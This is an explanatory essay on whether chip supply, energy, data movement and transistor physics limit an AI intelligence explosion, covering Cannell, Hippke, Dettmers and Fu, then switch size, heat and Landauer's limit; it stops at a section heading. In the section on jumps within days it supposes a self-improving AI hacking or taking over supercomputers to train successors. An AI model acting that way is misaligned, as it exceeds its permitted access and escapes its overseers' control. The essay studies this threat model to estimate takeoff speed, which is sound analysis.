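Buying a thousand times as many chips helps only if someone can make them, power them and supply them with data. Some engineers think these practical limits will restrain a takeoff long before black holes or quantum speed limits do. They disagree about how much these limits rule out. Jacob Cannell argues mainly against a jump within days, while Tim Dettmers expects progress from better and bigger hardware to be almost over by the end of 2027.

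### The brain as a measuring stick

Cannell, an engineer who has worked on GPUs and neural networks, begins *Brain Efficiency* by linking the speed of AI takeoff to the brain's energy efficiency. If the brain uses a million times as much energy as the best practical machine would need for the same work, hardware could improve by six orders of magnitude after AI reaches the human level. Cannell equates this with about two decades of ordinary progress, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a much shorter time (a hard takeoff). If the brain is close to the practical limits, engineers will use up most of the available improvement just to match it, and takeoff will be slower.

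These limits apply to irreversible hardware, which includes almost all computers. Such hardware erases information as it works and therefore has to release heat. Cannell puts the brain within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size. Yudkowsky thinks it is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. They disagree mainly about how much energy it takes to switch a bit reliably and send it along a wire.

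If Cannell is right that no irreversible machine can be much more efficient than the brain, the efficiency of present hardware can double only about four to seven more times. NVIDIA's 100-megawatt data centre performs 7 × 10^20 eight-bit FLOP per second, or 7 × 10^12 per joule. Cannell puts the brain's power use at about 10 watts. At Hutter's range of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP per joule, which makes it 14 to 140 times as efficient as the data centre.

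But the brain runs on 10 watts because the body can't easily fuel or cool one that uses more, and a machine can draw as much power as its owner will pay for. Nobody knows how to build an artificial brain as efficient as a real one, but Cannell estimates that one running a thousand times faster would use about 10 kilowatts and give off about as much heat per square centimetre as a GPU. Six Rubin GPUs use more power than that. So even if Cannell is right about efficiency, physics would permit the thousandfold rise that Loosemore counts as an explosion, at least in speed. Heat becomes a serious obstacle at a million times the brain's speed, where the same machine would use 10 megawatts and its surface would be hotter than the Sun's.

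### Why a jump within days lacks the hardware

In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, which he wrote in 2023, Cannell considers the total supply of computation as well as its efficiency. He treats an AI's capability as limited by

(capability per FLOP) × (FLOP per joule) × (joules available),

or by the same product with dollars in place of joules, whichever is smaller. For a jump within days, an AI has to raise some combination of these factors by many orders of magnitude in that time. Cannell thinks a sudden software gain of that size is unlikely, which leaves hardware.

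New GPUs take months or years to arrive, and new chip factories take longer. Renting or hacking existing machines wouldn't help much either, because developers would probably need one of the world's largest supercomputers just to train the AI, and there is no supercomputer thousands of times larger for it to take over. Yudkowsky answers that nanotechnology, meaning molecular machines, could build new hardware quickly. Cannell replies that living cells are already about as good as such machines can be, so a workable version would produce something like brains in vats, which would take years to train. This is the most speculative part of his case, and much weaker than his point about GPU lead times, because the efficiency of cells doesn't rule out other designs.

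Cannell also estimates how long one round of self-improvement would take. He assumes that the AI has to train a successor from scratch, and that each new level of capability takes ten times as much computation as the last. In 2023 he put the world's stock of high-end GPUs at under a million. A million GPUs at 10^15 FLOP per second each perform 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a day. He estimates that training a human-level AI takes 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. If it takes 10^26, the next level needs 10^27 FLOP, or 12 days. If it takes 10^24, Cannell allows perhaps three levels in a week. That is slightly generous, because the first two would take 31 hours together and the third another 12 days.

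The stock of GPUs has grown since then. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* counts about 48,000 racks sold of the two NVIDIA models that preceded Vera Rubin. Each rack holds 72 GPUs, for a total of about 3.5 million, and each GPU performs about 2.5 × 10^15 sixteen-bit FLOP per second.

| Size of training run | One million GPUs (Cannell, 2023) | The 48,000 racks (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 hours | 19 minutes |
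| 10^26 FLOP | 28 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 10^27 FLOP | 12 days | 1.3 days |
| 10^28 FLOP | 116 days | 13 days |

These racks alone make a round about nine times as fast, which allows almost one more tenfold step in the same time. The times assume every chip runs at peak speed. At a more realistic 20% of peak, the run of 10^27 FLOP would take about a week. The AI would also need control of nearly all the racks, and Cannell guessed that only about a tenth of the world's GPUs were available to rent. Training spread over many distant sites would have to work as well as training in one place. If it didn't, he thinks the useful computation would fall by a factor of 10 to 100.

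Cannell's assumption that every improvement needs a full retraining run may not hold. An AI that found a better way to train a model of the same size, or improved an existing model with a short extra run, would not need to wait for ten times the computation. Still, his argument is a good reason to doubt a hardware-driven jump within days. It is much weaker against a takeoff lasting a few years, which is long enough to build factories.

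### Energy bills and diminishing returns

The astrophysicist Michael Hippke argued in *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* that energy requirements could stop an intelligence explosion, whether it is fast or slow. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks. Hippke assumes that reversible computing is impractical, so each operation uses a minimum amount of energy, and that better algorithms eventually run out. He also assumes that intelligence grows more slowly than computation. Running a chip faster raises its power use disproportionately, and dividing work among more processors or more copies of an AI is never perfectly efficient. In his example, an AGI with an intelligence of 200 points uses one kilowatt, and a few more points might take ten times the power.

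Hippke's energy figure undermines his conclusion. He puts the minimum cost at about one euro per 10^22 FLOP, which is about 40 times cheaper than running a Rubin data centre at peak speed on electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, a human lifetime of learning (10^24 FLOP) would cost 100 euros, and a training run of 10^27 FLOP would cost 100,000 euros. Another objection, made in one of the replies, is that his price reflects current technology and is not a fundamental limit.

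The argument therefore depends on how quickly returns diminish. If Hippke's example is right, six tenfold increases take the machine from a kilowatt to a gigawatt and add perhaps 20 or 30 points. That would be a cap, but he offers the example as an illustration, without data. Small measured gains can also have large effects. One commenter notes that gorillas have 56% as many cortical neurons as humans, yet a human is far more than twice as useful economically. Another points out that the relation between computation and performance can improve as researchers find better methods.

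Another commenter, like Loosemore, considers a finite rise enough, and would still call it a singularity if AI improved itself for a week and stopped ten doublings beyond the human level. The commenter adds that a computer could be 10,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain and still cost less to run than the minimum wage in many countries. If the brain uses 10 watts, such a computer would use 100 kilowatts, which costs $8 an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. That is below the minimum wage in much of western Europe.

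The human brain is also the best evidence that high intelligence needs little energy. A commenter calculated that a very intelligent person's brain uses about 3 megawatt-hours by age 20, and put the price at $30 or less. That would require electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour or less, but at ten cents the total is still only $300. Hippke answered that a baby starts with some 700 megabytes of information in its DNA, which took evolution millions of years and an enormous amount of energy to find. The commenter replied that copying this information takes almost no energy, however much was used to discover it.

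Both have a point. The human brain shows that physics permits a highly intelligent system that learns and runs on the energy in a few hundred dollars' worth of electricity. Finding such a design could still be very expensive, and the brain's existence does not show that engineers can match it in silicon. But AI developers don't have to repeat evolution's search from the beginning, since they can train their models on what people have already written.

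### Dettmers's case that hardware is nearly exhausted

Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is known for methods that let AI models run on low-precision numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, he accuses believers in superintelligence of forgetting that computation is physical (Dettmers, 2025).

His main physical argument is about moving data from distant parts of a computer's memory to the circuits that do arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but they help much less with moving data. Dettmers says the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. The problem can be seen in a processor's caches, small memories that keep data close to the arithmetic circuits. All levels of cache use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because their data is farther away.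 Designers now give most of a chip's area to memory. Dettmers says they could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 FLOP per second, but could not supply it with data fast enough to make that speed useful.

Dettmers claims that GPUs reached their best performance per dollar in about 2018, and that the gains since then came from features that designers can add only once. These include the Tensor Core, a circuit that multiplies whole blocks of numbers, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits in stacks beside the processor. Lower precision has been especially important. A chip can do more operations per second if each number has eight bits instead of 16, and more again with four bits, but designers cannot keep halving the number of bits. Dettmers's own research identified the best low-precision formats, and he thinks any further change would trade speed against memory. He expects better ways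 of connecting the chips in a rack to provide gains until 2026 or 2027.

The rest of the argument is economic. Dettmers believes that steady progress in any mature field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs were improving exponentially, AI companies could get steady gains for roughly steady spending. Without that improvement, their costs have to grow exponentially, and he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He thinks a superintelligent AI would face the same costs, and he expects it to fill gaps in what people can already do, without runaway growth.

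Exponentially growing costs would slow an AI's self-improvement, but they do not show where it would stop. The claim in Dettmers's title also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which requires a system to be able to do physical work. He expects robots to improve slowly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. Under his definition, a system that surpassed people at every kind of mental work, including AI research, would not be AGI if it couldn't also do physical work.

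### Fu's reply that chips sit idle

Dan Fu, a researcher at the University of California San Diego and Together AI, answered a week later. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu accepts that hardware has real constraints but thinks AI is nowhere near them. Leading training runs use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and finished models often use less than 10% when answering questions. Fu also calls models a lagging indicator, because developers trained the models of 2025 on older chips and had not yet made full use of clusters with more than 100,000 new ones.

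Low utilization supports Dettmers as well as Fu, because chips often sit idle while they wait for data. A Rubin GPU performs 17.5 × 10^15 eight-bit FLOP per second and reads 22 × 10^12 bytes per second from memory, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*. To stay busy, it must perform about 800 operations with every eight-bit number it reads. A model writing one word for one user needs each stored number for only about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time. The usual remedy is to serve hundreds of users together, so that each number is used in more operations every time it is read.

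Programmers can recover some of this waste quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* reports that software changes made the AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro run 110 times faster on an AMD chip within 26 days. This case is extreme because the model had only just started to run on the chip and was producing only 20 words or word fragments per second. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, so training at 20% utilization can speed up at most fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, and answering questions at 5% can speed up at most twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings. Like the features on Dettmers's list, Fu's headroom can therefore be used only once.

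This gain matters for takeoff mainly because it could come quickly. Fu reports that AI models already help write kernels, the programs that control a GPU's arithmetic. An AI that wrote better kernels would gain computation in days or weeks without a new factory, avoiding the lead times Cannell describes. But a fivefold gain is far short of the thousandfold rise in Loosemore's definition unless better algorithms add to it.

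### Both forecasts against the hardware of 2026

Epoch AI finds that AI chips' performance per dollar has grown by about 49% a year. NVIDIA's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016. Epoch weights each operation by its number of bits, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision doesn't count as an improvement. These gains are hard to reconcile with Dettmers's claim of a peak in 2018 unless one leaves out every improvement that came from a new feature, as he does. But if designers keep finding one-off features, buyers still get steady progress.

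A comparison at fixed precision is more favorable to Dettmers's argument. The table compares Rubin with the H100, NVIDIA's leading AI chip of 2022. It assumes that the H100 uses 700 watts and Rubin uses 1,800 watts, the figure given in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*.

| Precision | H100, FLOP per second | Rubin, FLOP per second | Gain in speed | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
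| 16-bit | 1.0 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^15 | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 8-bit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 9 times | 3.4 times |
| 4-bit (the H100 has to use 8-bit) | 2.0 × 10^15 | 35 × 10^15 | 18 times | 7 times |

The 16-bit row shows that efficiency gains slowed sharply. The chips' speed kept pace with the trend of 36% a year in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, but largely because they used more power. Performance per watt rose 1.6 times in four years, or about 12% a year, while Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* found a historical rate of 40%. The 16-bit figure probably understates progress, since designers now devote more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic. At eight bits, which both chips support, efficiency still rose by about 36% a year. Moving to four bits doubled the gain again,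 but engineers can't repeat that step many times.

Dettmers's point about moving data also has some support. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, Rubin does four-bit arithmetic for training 3.5 times as fast as the previous generation, its memory delivers data 2.8 times as fast, and its links to other GPUs are twice as fast. The gain shrinks as the data has to travel farther, as he would expect. But he had ruled out meaningful improvements, and memory 2.8 times as fast is one. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) predicts that programs not rewritten for the new chips will run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as on the previous rack.

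Dettmers made similar forecasts in 2015, when he estimated that running the algorithms of a human brain takes at least 10^21 FLOP per second and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near* disputes the estimate because Dettmers multiplied the number of connections between neurons by the number of branches they sit on, as if every connection interacted with every branch. Adding the two numbers instead, and simplifying how the model handles time, gives a figure about 50,000 times lower. A Rubin data centre could now match even the original figure, using about 140 megawatts with eight-bit arithmetic or about 625 megawatts with 16-bit arithmetic.

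In a comment on the forum LessWrong about five years later, Dettmers expected chips to reach hard physical boundaries "within a couple of years" and to gain at most two more orders of magnitude in capability. He was roughly right about single chips. Rubin performs 13 times as many 16-bit FLOP per second as NVIDIA's best GPU of 2020, and 56 times as many if it uses eight-bit numbers. But he was badly wrong in predicting that AI models would not improve much further. Developers used far more chips and better methods, so the models improved much more than the chips did.

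Dettmers had suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau, but by late 2026 the leading models were again far more capable than those of a year earlier. This fits Fu's view that the models of 2025 did not yet reflect the newest hardware, although better software may explain much of the improvement. According to *The Price of Progress* (2025), the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year, and better algorithms account for about a factor of three. The forecast of one or two more years of scaling runs to the end of 2027, so the progress of 2026 does not refute it.

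Fu and Dettmers agreed more in practice than their essays suggest. When they debated on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* in January 2026, Fu said that AI agents had become good enough to help with GPU kernels, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. Earlier that month, Dettmers had written that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. His position suggests that a person can expect hardware to stagnate and still expect AI to do most office work.

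### Physics, factories and money

The claims in this dispute have different foundations, and some are much easier to overcome than others.

| Claim | Mainly rests on | What could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible hardware cannot be much more efficient than the brain (Cannell) | Physics, for one kind of hardware | Reversible computing |
| Moving data costs more than arithmetic (Dettmers) | Physics and chip design | Memory closer to the processor |
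| New GPUs take months or years to arrive (Cannell) | Manufacturing | Factories and stocks of chips built in advance |
| Intelligence grows more slowly than computation (Hippke) | Observed trends, and partly physics | Better algorithms |
| Scaling has one or two years left (Dettmers) | Economics | Higher revenue from AI |
| Chips do a fifth of the work they could (Fu) | Software and data movement | Better kernels, up to 100% |

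Manufacturing capacity seems likely to remain scarce for years. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that by 2030 the main constraint on AI computing would be ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the finest chip patterns. He also expected a severe shortage of memory, but no shortage of electricity in the United States. Spending can slowly ease such constraints. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* calculates that Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could pay for three years of investment by TSMC, which manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. Political decisions could also delay new capacity. SemiAnalysis judged in November 2026 that data-centre construction for 2027 was largely secure, but that a long freeze on permits in Texas could disrupt construction for 2028.

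AI companies' power use is growing so fast that economic limits could bind soon. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that it grows about threefold a year, and that Anthropic will have around 3 gigawatts at the end of 2026, with 10 gigawatts claimed for the end of 2027. By about the middle of 2031, a company that kept tripling from 3 gigawatts would need as much electricity as the whole United States uses now. Long before then, it would need enough paying customers to cover the cost of the power stations.

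## How small and fast a switch can be

Dettmers's claim that hardware is nearly exhausted depends partly on how much further transistors can shrink. Quantum uncertainty already affects ordinary chips because it lets electrons leak through very small switches. In 2003, industry researchers used the uncertainty relations to estimate the smallest and fastest possible electron-based switch. Present chips are still far from that size. A chip packed with such switches would vaporize, so cooling becomes a problem well before switches reach that limit.

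### A transistor as a barrier

In a transistor, electrons can flow from one end, the source, to the other, the drain, through a short strip of semiconductor called the channel. When the transistor is off, the channel is an energy barrier, like a hill between two valleys. A voltage on the gate, an electrode next to the channel, lowers the barrier and lets the electrons through.

Even when the transistor is off, some electrons get across. Heat occasionally gives one enough energy to go over the top, with a probability of about

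e^(−E/kT),

where E is the height of the barrier, k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, lowering the barrier by 0.06 electronvolts multiplies this leakage by ten.

An electron can also go through the barrier, which classical physics forbids. Quantum mechanics describes the electron as a wave that fades inside the barrier but does not stop at its edge. If the barrier is thin, part of the wave reaches the far side, and the electron sometimes turns up there. Physicists call this tunnelling. For a barrier of width a and an electron of mass m, the probability is roughly

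e^(−2a√(2mE)/ħ).

Because the width is in the exponent, a slightly thinner barrier can leak far more. *Nanoelectronic Scaling Tradeoffs* (Zhirnov, 2003) gives a barrier height of about 0.4 electronvolts for a transistor with a 9-nanometre gate. Electrons in silicon can move as if they had a fifth of their normal mass, which makes tunnelling easier. With that mass, the chance of tunnelling through a 0.4-electronvolt barrier is about 5 × 10^-13 at a width of 10 nanometres and 7 × 10^-7 at 5 nanometres, more than a million times higher. Below about 5.5 nanometres, more electrons tunnel through the barrier than pass over it.

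This rough calculation fits what engineers have found. The magazine Asterisk cites a 2015 estimate of 4 to 5 nanometres for the shortest workable gate, and Semiconductor Digest reports that Intel has made a silicon transistor with a 6-nanometre gate in the laboratory.

Electrons also tunnel through the insulating layer between the gate and the channel. Xue and Ratner write in *Molecular Electronics* that a layer of silicon dioxide wastes too much power if it is much thinner than one nanometre, or five layers of atoms. Chipmakers got around this by switching to insulators that give the gate the same control over the channel with a thicker layer.

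### The smallest switch at room temperature

Researchers at the Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry research body, and Intel calculated the limits of such a switch in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling* (Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, 2003). They began with the lowest energy barrier that could hold any information. If an electron has an even chance of crossing the barrier by itself, its position no longer records anything. Setting the probability of crossing, e^(−E/kT), to one half gives E = kT ln 2, the same energy as the Landauer limit. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

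An electron that stays behind this barrier has a kinetic energy below E, so its momentum is at most √(2mE). The uncertainty relation for position and momentum then gives a smallest width of about

ħ/√(2mE) = (1.05 × 10^-34) ÷ (7.2 × 10^-26) ≈ 1.5 × 10^-9 metres,

or 1.5 nanometres. The relation for energy and time gives a shortest switching time of about

ħ/E ≈ 3.7 × 10^-14 seconds,

or 0.04 picoseconds. The time-energy relation can be misleading, but here it makes little difference, since the Margolus–Levitin theorem gives 0.06 picoseconds for the same energy.

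If each switch occupies a square 1.5 nanometres wide, a square centimetre holds 4.7 × 10^13 of them. Suppose that every switch turns its barrier energy into heat each time it operates, and operates as fast as it can. The heat from each square centimetre is then

(4.7 × 10^13) × (2.9 × 10^-21) ÷ (3.7 × 10^-14) ≈ 3.7 million watts.

The Sun's surface gives off about 6,000 watts per square centimetre. In his slides, Zhirnov gives a slightly higher figure and writes that the circuit would vaporize when turned on.

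A useful chip would give off even more heat, because a switch that loses its bit half the time is no good for computing and a more reliable one needs a higher barrier. A barrier of 12 kT, which fails about six times in a million, is 17 times as high as one that fails half the time. A higher barrier also lets the switches be smaller and faster, so the power per unit area at maximum density and speed is 2mE³/ħ³, which grows as the cube of the barrier height E. The more reliable chip would therefore give off about 5,000 times as much heat.

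Zhirnov and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1,000 watts per square centimetre for the most heat that a flowing coolant can remove from silicon. In an experiment, water running through tiny channels in the silicon removed 790 watts. The designer must therefore keep

(switches per cm²) × (operations per second) × (energy per operation)

below about 1,000 watts. At the minimum energy and full density, each switch could operate only 7 billion times a second, instead of 27 trillion. At full speed, a square centimetre could hold only 13 billion switches, less than half as many as the densest chips have now.

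Heat removal is therefore a nearly 4,000 times stricter limit than uncertainty, even for a switch too unreliable to use. Zhirnov and colleagues concluded that engineers, who had improved speed and density together for decades, would soon have to choose between them. They also doubted that any other electron-based switch would improve much on silicon.

### Is 1.5 nanometres really the minimum?

Craig Lent's group at the University of Notre Dame designs molecular switches in which electrons shift between positions but no current flows. Lent, Liu and Lu (2006), in *Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata and the limits to binary logic*, objected that molecules storing a bit across only 0.6 nanometres already exist. They argued that a switch can always be made smaller if its barrier is also raised. Halving the width requires a barrier four times as high. In principle a switch could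 be far smaller than an atom, but engineers have only atoms and chemical bonds to build barriers with. They concluded that the lower limit comes from the Bohr radius, which sets the size of atoms, rather than from Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

Zhirnov and Cavin's *Comment on 'Bennett clocking of quantum-dot cellular automata'* (2007) defended the 1.5 nanometres as a simple estimate of when tunnelling becomes significant. That is reasonable for a barrier of kT ln 2, but Lent is right that 1.5 nanometres isn't a minimum for every switch. By Zhirnov's formula, a width of 0.6 nanometres needs a barrier about six times as high, or 0.1 electronvolts, which is small compared with the energy of a chemical bond.

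The correction doesn't help with heat. Lent and colleagues calculate that switches one nanometre wide, operating 100 billion times a second and losing 0.1 electronvolts each time, would give off 160,000 watts per square centimetre. They think molecular computers could work only if each switch loses much less energy than that.

### Powell's date for the end of Moore's law

The physicist James Powell used uncertainty to calculate a date. Powell (2009), in *Квантовое ограничение закона Мура*, a Russian translation of his 2008 article "The Quantum Limit to Moore's Law", took the electron as the smallest possible part of a transistor. For its size he used the Compton wavelength,

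h/mc ≈ 2.43 × 10^-12 metres,

which he treated as the limit to how precisely an electron can have a position. Transistor features in 2008 measured 45 nanometres, about 18,500 times as much. Powell assumed that they would halve every two years. Since 18,500 is about 2^14.2, reaching the Compton wavelength would take 28.4 years, and Moore's law would end in 2036.

The arithmetic is correct, but the method is wrong. Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on the area each one takes up. Halving the length of every feature makes room for four times as many transistors, so if their number doubles every two years, the length halves only every four years. With this correction, Powell's method gives about 2065.

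The endpoint is also unrealistic, because neighbouring atoms in silicon are 0.235 nanometres apart, almost a hundred times the Compton wavelength, and transistors can't be built from anything smaller than atoms. Powell acknowledges that heat and leakage may stop the shrinking sooner, and says Gordon Moore told him that other atomic limits would keep engineers from getting close to this one.

Powell's rule gives a feature size of 0.09 nanometres for 2026, which is less than the distance between atoms. The corrected rule gives 2.0 nanometres, which happens to match the name of the newest manufacturing process but none of its dimensions.

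### Real dimensions in 2026

TSMC has produced chips with its "2 nm" process, N2, in volume since the last quarter of 2025, according to TechSpot's *TSMC 2nm N2 process officially enters volume production*. All About Industries' *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap* says such names stopped matching any measurable part of a chip around the 22- and 28-nanometre generations. Samavedam's *Innovations to Enable Future Logic* lists 42 to 45 nanometres from one gate to the next and 20 to 22 nanometres from one wire to the next for a 2 nm process.

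A gate takes up only part of the distance from one gate to the next. The rest holds the electrical contacts and the insulating spacers around them. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reports that an early white paper for the industry's roadmap expected channels to stop shrinking at around 12 nanometres. If gates are 12 nanometres long and repeat every 48 nanometres, halving their length shortens that distance by only an eighth.

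TechInsights estimates that N2 has 313 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 238 million for Intel's rival process (reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, 2025). At N2's density, the average transistor occupies a square 57 nanometres wide. Zhirnov's 1.5-nanometre switches would be 1,500 times as dense, but an analysis on the industry site SemiWiki puts the practical limit at about 1.5 billion transistors per square millimetre, less than five times N2's density. Reaching that limit would require channels less than a nanometre thick, made of materials other than silicon.

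The Belgian research centre imec expects slow progress towards that limit. The table's dimensions come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Designers build logic circuits from standard cells, which are small blocks of transistors with a fixed height. Multiplying this height by the distance between gates gives a rough measure of the area logic needs.

| Process class | Expected year | Distance between gates (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Density compared with N2 |
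|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | In production | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 | 98 | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 | 80 | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

This is one doubling about every seven years. The distance between gates hardly changes, although the earlier white paper had expected it to fall to 24 nanometres. Progress is already slow, with N2 only about 1.15 times as dense as the process before it, according to Jones (2025) in *IEDM 2025*. Roadmaps can be wrong in either direction, and many past predictions that transistors would stop shrinking were wrong. Still, smaller transistors alone seem unlikely to provide more than two or three further doublings in density, and a thousandfold rise would need ten.

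### Clock speed and heat

Asterisk's claim that clock speeds have been flat since 2004 is nearly true. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz then, and the fastest now reach a little over 6. NVIDIA's H100 runs at just under 2 gigahertz. At 6 gigahertz a clock tick lasts about 170 picoseconds, more than 4,000 times Zhirnov's minimum, partly because a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors and wires in each tick.

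Heat, not quantum uncertainty, limits clock speeds. By the time-energy uncertainty relation, a switch that takes one picosecond needs at least 0.004 electronvolts, which is orders of magnitude less than real circuits use, according to the National Academies' *Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Introduction to Nanoelectronics* (2010) shows that charging and discharging a gate uses energy proportional to the square of the voltage. For decades engineers lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, so they could fit in more transistors and run them faster without making the chip much hotter. But a lower voltage also leaves less room for a high barrier, and every 0.06 electronvolts taken off the barrier increases the thermal leakage tenfold. Once leakage kept engineers from lowering the voltage much further, raising clock speeds made chips hotter.

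Power per unit area has therefore changed little. According to the MIT notes, typical chips in 2010 were approaching 100 watts per square centimetre. The H100 uses 700 watts on a chip of 8.1 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. Rubin uses 1,800 watts on two chips of about 8 square centimetres each, or roughly 110 watts per square centimetre, although some of that power goes to its memory. The 2001 industry roadmap had projected 93 for 2016. Transistor density has risen enormously in that time, but clock speeds have barely changed, much as Zhirnov and colleagues expected. Their estimate for the best cooling suggests that power per unit area may be able to rise another tenfold.

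### Stacking transistors

Zhirnov's maximum density applies to a single flat layer. Ten layers hold ten times as many switches per square centimetre, without making the switches smaller. Imec expects that from about 2033 chipmakers will start stacking the two types of transistor that logic circuits need, instead of placing them side by side. Semiconductor Digest reports that TSMC has already built such a stacked pair with 48 nanometres between gates. The Bekenstein bound would eventually limit how much information a thick stack could hold, but no design comes close to it.

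Heat still has to leave through the outside of the chip, so each new layer adds to the heat passing through every square centimetre of surface. The inner layers are also farther from the coolant. Ten layers that each give off 100 watts per square centimetre would reach the estimated cooling limit of 1,000. A hundred layers could give off only 10 watts per square centimetre each, so they would perform no more operations per second than the ten unless each operation used less energy.

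Stacking works better for memory than for logic, because most memory cells are idle at any moment. Samsung has predicted 1,000 layers by 2030, according to Asterisk. Stacking can also help with logic by putting memory closer to the arithmetic circuits, which reduces the energy spent on moving data. But it cannot multiply computing speed indefinitely without large gains in energy efficiency or cooling.

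### Assumptions that engineers could change

Zhirnov's calculation assumes a switch at room temperature. A colder switch can have a lower barrier, but a refrigerator has to pump its heat out to warmer surroundings. For a chip that gives off 100 watts, a perfect refrigerator would use about 290 watts to keep it at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and 7,000 watts to keep it at 4.2 kelvin. The energy used for cooling cancels the saving from the lower barrier. Tunnelling doesn't weaken in the cold, so the barrier also has to be higher than heat alone would require, which raises the total further. By Zhirnov and colleagues' formula, running a switch with a 1.5-nanometre barrier at 4 kelvin takes more than eight times as much energy in total as running it at room temperature. Cold surroundings, such as deep space, would remove the need for a refrigerator. But at the minimum energy,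 a switch at 3 kelvin would be ten times as wide as one at room temperature and take a hundred times as long to switch.

Something other than electrons could also carry information. The minimum width of the barrier is inversely proportional to the square root of the carrier's mass, so a barrier 43 times thinner could in principle hold back a proton, which is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. Atoms are too large to build a barrier that thin, though. Some memristors, components whose resistance depends on the charge that has passed through them, work by moving atoms, and Asterisk reports laboratory versions about one nanometre across. But heavier particles move more slowly at the same energy. One experimental optical switch is 1,000 times faster than a transistor, but the channels that guide the light have to be hundreds of nanometres wide.

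A bit can also be stored in an electron's spin instead of the position of a charge. Spin makes the electron a tiny magnet that can point up or down. Flipping it in a strong magnetic field of 1.5 tesla takes only 2.8 × 10^-23 joules, according to Zhirnov's slides. But that is less than a hundredth of kT at room temperature, so heat flips an unprotected spin almost at random, and a reliable spin memory needs a barrier too. Lent and Zhirnov, who disagree about much else, both hold that charge and spin face similar energy limits.

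In 2005 the American chip industry set up a research programme to find a successor to the transistor. Its priorities included finding alternatives to charge for representing information. The aim was to have a successor by around 2020, according to *Device and Architecture Outlook for Beyond CMOS Switches* (Bernstein, Cavin and colleagues, 2010). In 2026 leading processors still use silicon transistors that store and move charge.

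Heat estimates depend most on the assumption that a switch loses its whole barrier energy every time it operates. Lent and colleagues argue that very little of that energy has to become heat if a circuit lowers the barrier gradually, moves the electron and raises the barrier again. Zhirnov and Cavin reply that changing a barrier means moving charge through wires, whose resistance always wastes some energy. Lent accepts that some loss is inevitable, but compares it to friction in an engine, which better design can keep reducing.

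## How much energy computation must cost

Erasing information releases a minimum amount of heat that better circuit design cannot remove, though it can keep reducing other energy losses. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out this minimum in 1961, and the best AI chips of 2026 use several million times as much energy. Ordinary transistors can probably close only about a third of that gap, measured in orders of magnitude. A computer that never erased information would not be subject to the minimum.

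### From two states to one

A memory cell that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 on average. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb heat Q, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2.

Erasing one bit at 300 kelvin releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules, or 0.018 electronvolts, as heat. This minimum exists because the laws of motion never merge two distinct states into one. If a memory cell no longer shows whether it held 0 or 1, the difference must survive elsewhere, in the random motion of nearby atoms.

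Only operations that merge states require this energy. Someone who knows that a cell holds 1 can turn it into 0 with a NOT operation, which loses no information because a second NOT restores the 1. AND merges states because three of its four possible input pairs give 0. If all four pairs are equally likely, the inputs carry two bits and the output only 0.81, so a circuit that discards the inputs loses 1.19 bits.

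An erasure that sometimes fails can be cheaper. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum is

kT [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

Erasing a bit takes at least 0.49 kT of energy at 95% reliability and 0.69 kT at perfect reliability. The minimum energy for near-perfect erasure is therefore small, although real devices use far more.

### Beads, magnets and vortices

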